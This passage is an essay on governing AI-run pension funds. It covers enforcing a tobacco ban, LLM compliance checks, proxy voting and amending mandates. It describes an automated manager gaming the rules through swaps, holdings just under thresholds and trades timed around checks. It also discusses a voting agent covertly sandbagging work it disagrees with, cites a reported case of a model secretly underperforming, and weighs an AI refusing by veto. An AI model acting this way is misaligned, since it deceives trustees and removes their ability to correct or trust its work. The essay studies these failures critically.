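These studies tested limits on weights, volatility and fees, but none tested excluding investments on moral grounds. Much of the mathematics still applies, because a ban is a cap of zero on an investment's weight. Penalties for oversized holdings can also be applied to tobacco shares, and projection can remove a banned company as easily as it trims a large holding.

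Bans are easier to enforce in one way, because the program can take tobacco companies off the list before the manager chooses anything. This is better than projecting them out afterwards. If Millbrook's manager put 1% of its £6.8 billion share portfolio into tobacco and the program then applied simple projection, it would spread that £68 million evenly over about two thousand other companies, adding about £34,000 to each holding whatever the company's size.

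Training an automated manager to follow rules is a poor way to enforce bans, because even a small breach of a ban matters. A fund that holds 34% in shares when the cap is 30% is still close to what its trustees wanted, but one that holds 4% in cigarette makers after promising to exclude them has broken that promise to its members. Exclusion lists also change. An engineer can add a company to a blocked list in a minute, but a system that learned the old list in training may need retraining before it avoids that company by itself.

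Enforcement also depends on which companies are labelled as tobacco, and no order check can correct wrong data or a bad definition. An automated manager adds a further danger if it both earns the returns and assigns the labels. Suppose a language model estimates that Harlow gets 4.8% of its revenue from tobacco, not 5.2%, and the model's score rises as a result. The order check would approve the purchase. Trustees should therefore have someone other than the manager supply the labels, and prevent the manager from changing them.

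### Can a language model do the checking?

Some firms may be tempted to have one language model check another. Bek and colleagues tested how well models can check compliance by giving them invented portfolios and mandates, with limits such as 5% in any company, 25% in any sector, and a cap on how strongly the portfolio may move with the market. The models had to say which limits the portfolio met and, in a separate task, propose trades to fix a breach.

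| Task | Score unaided | Score with written procedures and tested programs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding breaches | 0.597 | 0.775 |
| Repairing them | 0.438 | 0.558 |

A perfect score would be 1. These are averages for eight models, leaving out a ninth that almost never submitted an answer. Models also lost marks for running out of time or returning an answer in the wrong format, so the scores are not simple error rates. Having the models write their own procedures beforehand raised the score for finding breaches only to 0.651. Part of the weakness was in how the models accessed the tools, because when Bek and colleagues repeated the experiment with different agent software, the models scored 0.785 across all the risk tasks with the tools, compared with 0.325 without them.

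Newer models would surely do better, but the benchmark's correct answers came from an ordinary program that added up the holdings and compared them with the limits, so a fund already has a checker for this kind of rule that doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. Language models are more useful for finding out what Harlow sells, or for noticing that a proposed trade is odd in a way no rule mentions. A model that raises such a doubt should be able to stop an order and call a person, but it should not be able to approve an order that the program has rejected.

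### Logs and checks after trading

If a program repairs every draft portfolio, the final portfolios will show perfect compliance however often the automated manager proposed buying forbidden assets such as tobacco shares. The log therefore has to keep the draft as well as the result. Kukreja and colleagues record the draft, the rules it broke, the repaired portfolio and the distance between the draft and the repaired version. Cai and colleagues keep a record at every stage, and count breaches of the mandate separately from cuts made because a share is hard to sell, so that these cuts are not mistaken for breaches.

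For Millbrook, one entry might show that on March 14 the manager tried to put £12 million into Harlow and the tobacco rule blocked the order. It might also show which versions of the rule and the model were running, and which accounts supplied the 7% figure. A single entry is unimportant, but if blocked tobacco orders rise from two a month to ninety, the trustees should find out why, even though the fund never bought a share. A new version of the model may have started to treat the ban as an obstacle, or cigarette shares may have become cheap.

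Checking orders in advance is not enough, because trades do not always happen as planned. Suppose Millbrook has 69% of its £10 billion in shares and plans to sell £200 million of one company and use cash to buy £250 million of another. The two orders would bring its shares to 69.5% of the fund, within the limit. If the purchase goes through and the sale fails, the fund ends the day with 71.5% in shares, over the limit. In *Prediction Arena*, the platform compared its own record of each account with the exchange's after every round of trading. A fund should likewise compare its records with those of the bank that holds its assets, then run every rule again on what it actually owns.

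A holding can also break a rule when nobody trades, for example when a food company in the portfolio buys a cigarette maker. The fund then has no order to block, so it has to rely on the tobacco rule's monthly check and 90-day deadline for selling.

### Obeying the letter and defeating the purpose

Millbrook's original mandate bans the "shares or bonds" of tobacco companies. A manager could comply with that wording and still profit from Harlow through a total return swap, a contract in which a bank pays the fund whatever £20 million of Harlow's shares would have earned, including dividends, and the fund pays the bank interest. The fund's list of holdings would show a contract with a bank rather than tobacco shares. The bank will often buy the shares to protect itself, so the money may reach the same sellers as if the fund had bought them directly.

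An automated manager can find this route without intending to deceive anyone. If Harlow is attractive and the manager cannot buy its shares but is allowed to use a swap, the portfolio with the swap gets the highest score. How often systems would do this is unknown. Cai and colleagues left options out of their tests, Bek and colleagues did not cover derivatives, and the ten funds in the learned-mandate study offered no such opportunity.

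The remedy is to apply the ban to exposure, however the fund obtains it:

exposure = shares + bonds + the sum of (sensitivity × value of the shares covered by each contract)

Sensitivity measures how much a contract gains when the shares gain £1. The swap has a sensitivity of 1, so it counts as £20 million. An option to buy £10 million of shares, with a sensitivity of 0.5, counts as £5 million. The program should add up the sizes of the positions without letting opposite positions cancel. Otherwise a fund could own £5 million of Harlow's shares, bet £5 million on their fall, and report an exposure of zero while still appearing on the company's list of shareholders. A short list of permitted contracts is more practical than a ban on derivatives. A ban would be simpler, but pension funds have good reasons to use derivatives, such as protection against changes in interest rates.

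The system can also evade the rules without derivatives. It might fill the portfolio with companies that get 4.9% of their revenue from tobacco when the limit is 5%. Trustees can look for this by asking how much the fund holds in companies just under the limit. If such companies make up 1% of the market and 4% of the fund, the system is probably exploiting the threshold. The system might also buy a cigarette maker the day after the monthly check and sell it the day before the next, which trustees can address by having every order checked.

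Yıldız and colleagues found a less obvious version of the problem, which they call the safe-harbor effect. In an early version of their mandate, the limits for the three market states overlapped, and the system settled on nearly the same portfolio in all of them. They then deliberately varied the overlap. With the most overlap, the system broke no rule on any test day, but it made only 7% of the changes between market states that the mandate was meant to produce. That result would be acceptable if the trustees only wanted the fund to stay within certain bands, but if they wanted it to become more cautious in a crisis, the rules did not require it. The trustees could have found this out before training by checking whether one portfolio satisfied all three sets of limits.

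A rule meant to encourage diversification can also penalize it. One model in the *BiasMix-Finance* test put all of a cautious investor's money into a single broad bond fund. That broke the 25% cap on any one fund, even though the fund holds thousands of bonds, so the program had to move at least three quarters of the money elsewhere.

Trustees can look for such gaps by running the manager twice on the same day, once with tobacco allowed and once with it banned, and listing what it buys instead of Harlow. If the replacements are a software company and a railway, the ban is working. If they include a maker of cigarette filters, a chain of tobacconists just inside the limit for shops, and a swap with a bank, the trustees need to rewrite the rule.

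## Who decides when the rules run out or must change

Millbrook's rules settle which companies the fund may own, but not how it should vote its shares. Suppose the fund owns part of Pennyfield, an invented supermarket chain that gets 6% of its revenue from cigarettes, which is within the 20% limit for shops. Other shareholders propose that Pennyfield stop selling cigarettes by 2030, which would cost it about 2% of its profit. The members' dislike of tobacco is a reason to vote for the proposal, but the target return of 3% a year above inflation is a reason to vote against it. If Millbrook abstains, it leaves the decision to the other shareholders.

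A fund's mandate is harder to apply to shareholder votes than to purchases because there are so many votes. In 2025 Norges Bank Investment Management voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 shareholder meetings, or nearly 300 a day. Most were routine, and it voted with the company's board 94% of the time. But it judges shareholder proposals case by case and warns that it may vote differently on similar ones.

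### Five possible sources of judgement

The trustees have the best claim to fill gaps in the mandate, because they wrote it, they know why they banned tobacco, and members can take them to court. But they don't have time to consider every vote. If Millbrook's two thousand companies each put ten proposals to a vote, which is the Norwegian fund's average, the board faces 20,000 votes a year. At five minutes each, that is 1,667 hours of work for nine people who meet every quarter. They can write a voting policy and decide a few dozen hard cases, but somebody else has to identify those cases.

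Perhaps the members should decide, since the money is for them. The American fund manager Vanguard lets investors in some of its funds choose a voting policy from a menu. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 507,000 investors had done so by July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Investors holding 38% of the participating assets chose a policy of siding with company boards, and those holding 28% chose Vanguard's own policy. But only 2% of eligible investors took part in Vanguard's pilot, and a menu of general policies might not contain an answer about Pennyfield.

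Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor a language model that learns their views and predicts their vote on every proposal. The fund then adds up the predictions:

support = v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

where v is a member's share of the money and π is the predicted probability that the member would vote in favour. Suppose three members have pots of £300,000, £60,000 and £40,000, and the model puts their chances of supporting the Pennyfield proposal at 20%, 90% and 90%. Support comes to 37.5%, so the fund votes against. If each member counted equally, support would be 67%. Weighting by money makes sense in a mutual fund, but in a pension fund it mostly gives older members more votes than younger ones. A nurse who will join in 2060 gets no weight under either method.

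Fulay and colleagues hope that such models could eventually predict how people would vote if they had time to study each proposal. Those predictions would serve members' informed preferences, but they are hard to check. A fund can test predictions of actual votes by asking a sample of members, but to test predictions of informed votes it would have to inform the sample first. An older proposal, by the economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, would do this through assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would hear from experts, debate, and write guidelines for the fund's manager. Fulay and colleagues rightly object that so few people cannot represent everyone's views, that those who agree to attend may be unusual, and that companies might try to capture the assembly. But a board that now has no idea what its members think about cigarettes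 in supermarkets would still learn a good deal from one.

Law offers a public answer that people can appeal, but it rarely settles the substance of a decision. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued in December 2026, requires American advisers who vote on clients' behalf to understand the client's objectives and to investigate enough to avoid basing votes on materially wrong or incomplete information. A manager could meet both requirements and still vote either way on Pennyfield.

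The guidance also confirms that a manager and client may agree not to vote, or always to abstain. Another option is mirror voting, in which the fund splits its votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders, such as 70 to 30, so the percentages are the same as if it had not voted. That may suit a client who only wants the return on an index, but a fund with moral commitments would be giving up its only influence over the companies whose shares it keeps. A manager can't treat a contract that doesn't mention voting as permission not to vote, because the SEC interprets a general grant of discretion as including voting authority.

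The model's developer has some practical advantages, since it can test the model on thousands of past votes, publish its tendencies, and correct a fault for every client at once. But no member chose the developer, and it may have an interest in the result. For example, Google, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose shareholders elect its directors. If a fund let Gemini decide how to vote its Alphabet shares, Alphabet's own product would help choose those directors.

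That leaves the model's trained values, its learned tendencies about what is good or harmful. When nobody else fills a gap in the rules, these values do, because a model asked for a vote will normally produce one. This is partly welcome, since a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can often tell what a rule was meant to achieve and apply that understanding to all 20,000 votes. However, nobody chose those values with Millbrook in mind, trustees can't look them up, and the next version of the model may have different ones.

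At Millbrook, it would be sensible for the law to set the limits and the trustees to decide within them, using members' views as evidence. The model can find hard cases and suggest answers with reasons, and the developer can disclose how the model tends to behave. Pennyfield is then a fairly easy case. Millbrook's average holding is £3.4 million, so a permanent 2% loss of value would cost £68,000, or less than a thousandth of 1% of the fund. If the British tests for non-financial factors apply to votes as they do to purchases, trustees with good evidence that members share the concern may vote in favour.

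### AI-assisted voting in 2026

Many investors have long paid firms called proxy advisers to research shareholder proposals and recommend how to vote. Two firms dominate the market, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Germany's stock exchange company, Deutsche Börse, owns ISS, and a Canadian private equity firm owns Glass Lewis, according to *Proxy Advisors* (2026). Brian Daly of the SEC called them part of a "small oligopoly" in a January speech, printed in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). His best point was that many managers load a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default votes, and although they can override any of them, doing so takes effort.

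In the same month, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which looks after more than $7 trillion, replaced both firms with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, for its US votes. A company memo quoted by Banking Dive describes it as the first major investment firm "to fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in US voting. Accounts differ on how much the software decides. *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) says the firm relies solely on Proxy IQ. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says the system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, which leaves people with the final say. The second account is more precise and probably right. But Daly's remark about defaults applies to Proxy IQ too, and if portfolio managers almost never override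 it, the software is deciding in practice.

The evidence is better on how well a model applies someone else's voting policy. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021 and each side's arguments, then compared its recommendations with those of ISS.

| Proposals | What the model received | Agreement with ISS |
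|---|---|---|
| All 5,185 | The proposal and both sides' arguments | 71.7% |
| The 4,566 covered by an ISS guideline | The same, plus the guideline | 75.0% |
| The 619 without a guideline | The proposal and both sides' arguments | 42.8% |

The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because ISS supported 74% of all the proposals and a program that always answered "for" would have done about as well. The 42.8% is the most useful figure for trustees. Lee and Souther's totals imply that, without guidelines, the model supported about 87% of proposals, while ISS usually opposed those that its guidelines did not cover. When the policy gave no answer, the model therefore often disagreed with the firm whose judgement it was supposed to reproduce.

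Disagreeing with ISS does not make the model wrong. ISS sometimes broke its own guidelines, even ones that allowed no exceptions, and the model's recommendations helped to predict how shareholders voted even after Lee and Souther accounted for ISS's recommendations. But a small change in the prompt's wording also changed the results. When the prompt cast the model as a fund manager instead of an analyst at a proxy adviser, agreement fell from 75.0% to 72.2%, so at least 130 recommendations must have changed even though the proposals and the policy were the same.

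People also face more of these gaps than they used to. The share of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals that called for a case-by-case decision rose from about 15% in 2010 to about 45% by 2021. Case-by-case review lets an adviser consider a company's circumstances, but makes it harder to show that the adviser decided wrongly.

*The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) finds that an AI system is much better than ISS or Glass Lewis at deciding how to vote when the only aim is to raise the company's value. It presents this result as a benchmark rather than advice, since shareholders may also care about other things. Millbrook could use the benchmark to estimate roughly what voting according to its members' conscience costs in company value.

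### One developer's values in many funds

If hundreds of funds use the same model to decide questions their mandates don't cover, its developer could influence thousands of companies without owning a share in any of them. Suppose ten funds each own 3% of a company and face a question on which each is equally likely to vote for or against. If they decide independently, their votes in favour will average 15% of the company's shares, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and their votes will largely cancel out. If all ten follow one model, either 0% or 30% of the shares will be voted in favour, and 30% is enough to decide most close votes.

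Two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, already had this kind of power, and early evidence suggests that chatbots agree with one another less than the advisers do. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked four chatbots to choose sides in contested board elections between 2023 and 2025. On average the chatbots supported management 37% of the time, compared with 56% for ISS and 55% for Glass Lewis. Gemini did so in 23% of contests and Perplexity in 41%. In 38% of the contests, a chatbot changed its recommendation when the researchers repeated the question. The three researchers work for a communications consultancy that helps companies in such contests, so they have a commercial reason to find that chatbots need careful handling, but the variation they found is large.

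Inconsistency does not make chatbots independent, because a chatbot whose answers vary at random still has an average leaning, and that average shapes companies over thousands of votes. Another concern is that the reason the chatbots gave most often was what ISS and Glass Lewis had recommended, so those firms still influence votes through the chatbots, where a client may not notice it. Press releases made up nearly a third of the chatbots' citations, and Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies should issue more of them during a contest to influence the chatbots' answers.

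The proxy adviser ISS publishes its guidelines every year, so a company can read them, complain about them, and point out when ISS has departed from them. But a general-purpose model's leaning on an issue such as supermarkets selling cigarettes is not written down anywhere. That leaning would also affect more decisions than a proxy adviser's, because one model may choose a fund's shares, screen them for forced labour and vote them.

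Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, said on December 3 that advisers remain responsible for their votes and should rely less on any single source of advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Using several suppliers isn't enough to follow that advice, because voting services from three firms may all run on one developer's model. Trustees have to ask which model each service uses. A detailed voting policy helps more than a second supplier, because it leaves less for the model to decide. For what the policy leaves open, Millbrook's manager could run two models from different developers and send the votes they disagree on to a person. If they disagree on 5% of 20,000 votes, that is 1,000 cases a year, or about four each working day. Their agreement on the other 95% would be weaker evidence that those votes are right than it seems,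 because both models learned from much of the same text.

### When the model's values conflict with an instruction

Suppose the trustees consider Pennyfield and tell the voting agent to oppose the proposal. The instruction is lawful, but the agent's training leads it to judge the vote harmful to public health. The agent could comply, refuse openly, or appear to comply but deliberately do the job badly, for example by drafting a weak explanation of the vote or submitting the vote after the deadline.

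In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that a model should serve what people value and ordinarily take their instructions as the best guide to it, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI relies on values because more capable models meet more situations that no instruction covers, a problem trustees also face.

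In a pooled fund, it is unclear whose intent a model should follow. The user may be an analyst at the manager's firm, which works for the trustees, who hold the money for a saver such as Ruth. If the analyst asks for a shareholder vote that helps the manager's sister company, a model that obeys helps to betray Ruth. Whoever sets up the system should therefore put the fund's mandate in the model's standing instructions and give the mandate priority over any analyst's request.

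The model should usually comply, because the trustees have the authority to decide about Pennyfield, reasonable people disagree about it, and the model may be mistaken. It can state an objection and then do the work properly, as a good employee would. Refusing makes sense in far fewer cases, such as when the model is told to break the law or to hide a forbidden holding from members.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without telling the people who had assigned them.

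The case against secret underperformance rests on the fiduciary's duty of candour. When a system refuses openly, the trustees know the work has not been done and can reconsider the instruction, give the job to somebody else, or replace the system. If it underperforms in secret, they believe they have the work they asked for and see no reason to take any of these steps. A deliberately weak memo on why Pennyfield should keep selling cigarettes could also mislead the board into thinking there is no good argument for it. Sincerity does not excuse concealment, as the director in *Saxon Woods* found. The firm that runs the software owes the duty here, and it can't disclose what its own system hides from it.

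Some people would defend sabotage in extreme cases. Many of us admire the clerk who pretends to lose the files of people whom a cruel government wants to deport, since an open refusal might only have sent the files to a more obedient clerk. Similarly, if a fund told its agent to help a company conceal forced labour, deliberately botching the task in secret might save people whom an open refusal would not.

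Sabotage might help on that one occasion. But a developer can only train a model to sabotage tasks when the model judges that sabotage is justified, and that judgement can be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 tasks are monstrous, and that the model recognises 90% of those but wrongly condemns 1% of the rest. It would sabotage 18 monstrous tasks and about 200 innocent ones, and nobody would know which. If it refused openly instead, it would still withhold its help from the same 18, and a person could clear up each of the 200 mistakes with a short conversation. An open refusal also leaves a record that a regulator can read, which may help the labourers more than a badly written memo would.

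Open refusal can also cause problems. A refusal an hour before the vote leaves no time to find a replacement. A system that refused every instruction that conflicted with its preferences would be running the fund by veto, and if one model served hundreds of funds, its developer would hold that veto over all of them. Millbrook's contract should therefore include a short list of grounds for refusal, require notice several days before a deadline, and name the person who takes over.

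Trustees can also test whether an AI system is quietly underperforming, for example by comparing its rate of serious errors in 500 memos on tobacco proposals with its rate in 500 equally difficult memos on other subjects.

### Norway rewrites its ethics

Sometimes the mandate contains an answer, but the people in charge no longer like it. In November 2025 the Norwegian government appointed a committee to review the national fund's ethical framework and issued temporary guidelines to apply until a new one is ready. Norges Bank Investment Management explains that, under these guidelines, the central bank may reverse old exclusions but may not make new ones. The Council on Ethics can still monitor companies, point out where talks might help, and recommend reversals. At the time, the bank was in the process of excluding five more companies.

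The government chose to pause additions to the list while still allowing removals, when it could have frozen both. That is a moral decision, though a temporary one. Software that enforced the list would have complied with it fully all year while buying shares in any company whose misconduct came to light after the pause began.

The committee had nine members, with the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem in the chair, and it reported in October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) sets out its main proposals:

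- When the Council finds a risk of serious ethical breaches, the central bank should normally try to influence the company first, and exclude it only if that fails.
- The Council should go on assessing companies independently but stop recommending what to do about them. The bank would choose the measure.
- The ban on makers of nuclear weapons should stay, with an exception for companies based in countries that are allied with Norway and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

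The exception caused the most heated argument. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, calls it a paradox that Norway depends on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund may not own the companies behind it. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party says it is meaningless to shun companies that sell Norway defence equipment. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports equally blunt opposition. Oda Indgaard of the Greens called the idea "completely crazy", and the leader of the Labour Party's own youth wing argued that Norway can't earn money at the risk of wiping out humanity.

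Stoltenberg's paradox is weaker than it sounds, because a country can believe that it needs prisons and still not want its pension fund to profit from them. But the argument does weaken one defence of the ban, which is that making these weapons is a gross wrong and that shareholders are complicit in it. If that were true, a country that relies on the weapons for protection would already be far more complicit than a shareholder. Supporters of the ban do better to argue that the weapons are at most a terrible necessity, and that nobody should have a financial interest in there being more of them.

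The division of work between the Council and the bank may matter more in the long run. Amnesty objects that the Council would lose its power to recommend exclusion, that some assessments could become confidential, and that a company might stay in the fund even after talks had failed. Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* quotes John Peder Egenæs, who leads Amnesty in Norway, warning that some investments could become too important to exclude. But the bank holds the shares and meets the companies, so it should know best whether pressure is working. Its board also made the final decision under the old system, so the transfer of power is smaller than it seems from the headlines.

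The committee's proposal would end public recommendations from a body that isn't responsible for returns. When the bank chose to talk to Bolloré in 2024 although the Council had recommended exclusion, anyone could see that they disagreed and ask the bank to explain why. The committee wants exclusions and the reasons for them to stay public, but that would not reveal which companies the bank had decided to keep. If the government adopts the proposal, it could preserve most of this check by requiring the bank to publish its reasons whenever it keeps a company that the Council has judged to be a serious risk. The committee's proposals now go to a public hearing, and the government will then make its own.

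### The DAO, a fund that nobody could amend

Norway's process is slow and political, and some people would prefer a fund whose rules no minister can change. The DAO was an attempt to build one. In spring 2016, thousands of people put about $150 million in ether, a digital currency, into a fund with no trustees or manager. A program on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, held the money and counted investors' votes on what to finance. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

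The code mistakenly sent investors their withdrawals before reducing their balances. Suppose an attacker has a balance of 100. The DAO sends 100 to the attacker's own program, which responds by requesting another withdrawal. The balance is still 100, so The DAO pays again, and the cycle repeats. On June 17, 2016, somebody used this method to take about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund.

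The program had no trustee to halt the payments, and no court could order it to stop. By luck, the code held withdrawn money in a separate account for several weeks, during which the people who ran Ethereum's computers debated what to do. Some argued that the attacker had broken no rule, because the code was the rule. On July 20 most of them switched to a version of the ledger in which the money had moved to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the original ledger running, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

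People still decided in the end, because the DAO's designers had left the power to change the rules outside the fund, with whoever ran the network's computers, and had set no procedure for using it. Investors got their money back because the theft was enormous and the network was young. A nurse whose pension depended on similar code could not count on thousands of strangers to change the ledger for her.

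### How courts revise obsolete trusts

Trust law has dealt with outdated instructions for centuries. If the purpose of a charitable gift becomes impossible or impractical, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, Old French for "as near as possible". *Jackson v Phillips* (1867) concerned money that a Boston man had left to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while the case was under way, so the highest court of Massachusetts gave the money to causes that helped formerly enslaved people, which it judged closest to what the donor had been trying to achieve.

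Courts are much less willing to change how a fund is used just because they can think of a better use. Beryl Buck left shares in an oil company to help the needy and serve other charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. After a takeover of the company, the gift grew from about $10 million to more than $250 million. The foundation managing the gift asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, where it would have done more good. In 1986 a court refused, because spending the money in Marin was still possible.

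Under English law, the beneficiaries of a private trust can change or end it if they are all adults and all agree. Unborn beneficiaries cannot agree, so the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a judge consent on their behalf, usually only if the change benefits them. Judges consider more than money when they assess that benefit. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), the Court of Appeal refused to let a family move its trusts to Jersey to save tax, partly because it doubted that uprooting the children would be good for them.

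Pension funds rarely need a court to change their rules, because the rules normally include a power to amend them. British law limits that power by protecting what members have already earned. Millbrook could use the power to offer new members a smaller pension from next year, but not to cut what Ruth has built up since she was 27, unless she agreed or received something of equal value.

### Binding the future or leaving it free

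The main argument for binding later boards is that they will be tempted to abandon the fund's principles. A government short of money may want to raid a national fund, and a board may find that its principles are costing the fund money. Future citizens can't defend themselves, so a rule that is hard to change protects them. The argument for leaving later boards free is that founders can't foresee what will happen or what people will come to believe. Donors in 1860 could not foresee abolition, and trustees in 2026 don't know what people will think of today's farms or treatment of AI. Later people will know more, and they are the ones the fund will affect.

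Delay can protect a fund from many of the temptations while still allowing its rules to change. Suppose that in any three-year term there is a 10% chance that a majority of the board wants to raid the fund. If one board can change the fund's purpose, the risk is 10% a term, but requiring two successive boards to agree reduces it to 1% if their views are independent. Successive boards influence each other, so the true figure would be higher. Urgent corrections would also take three years longer, which is too slow for a flaw like The DAO's. Trustees therefore need a separate power to stop payments or trades immediately, which should lapse after a few months so that nobody can use it to change the fund permanently.

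Different parts of a mandate deserve different amounts of protection. For Millbrook, the arrangement might look like this.

| What changes | Example | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | A food company buys a cigarette maker | Whoever supplies the labels, but not the manager | At once |
| A rule | The 5% threshold becomes 3% | The trustees, with published reasons | At the next meeting |
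| A commitment | The tobacco ban ends | The trustees, after asking members | Two votes, a year apart |
| The purpose | The fund does something other than pay pensions | Whoever the trust deed names, or a court | Slowly, and never by taking back pensions already earned |

An automated manager should have no power over the decisions in the last three rows. It can report that the tobacco ban has become expensive, or that the tone of members' letters has changed, and leave the decision to people.

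Where a model fills gaps in the mandate, replacing it with a version that has different leanings in effect amends the mandate. Before accepting an update, Millbrook's trustees could have the new version redo last year's 20,000 votes under the same policy. If 600 votes differ, someone should read them to find out whether the new version is applying the policy better or applying a different one.
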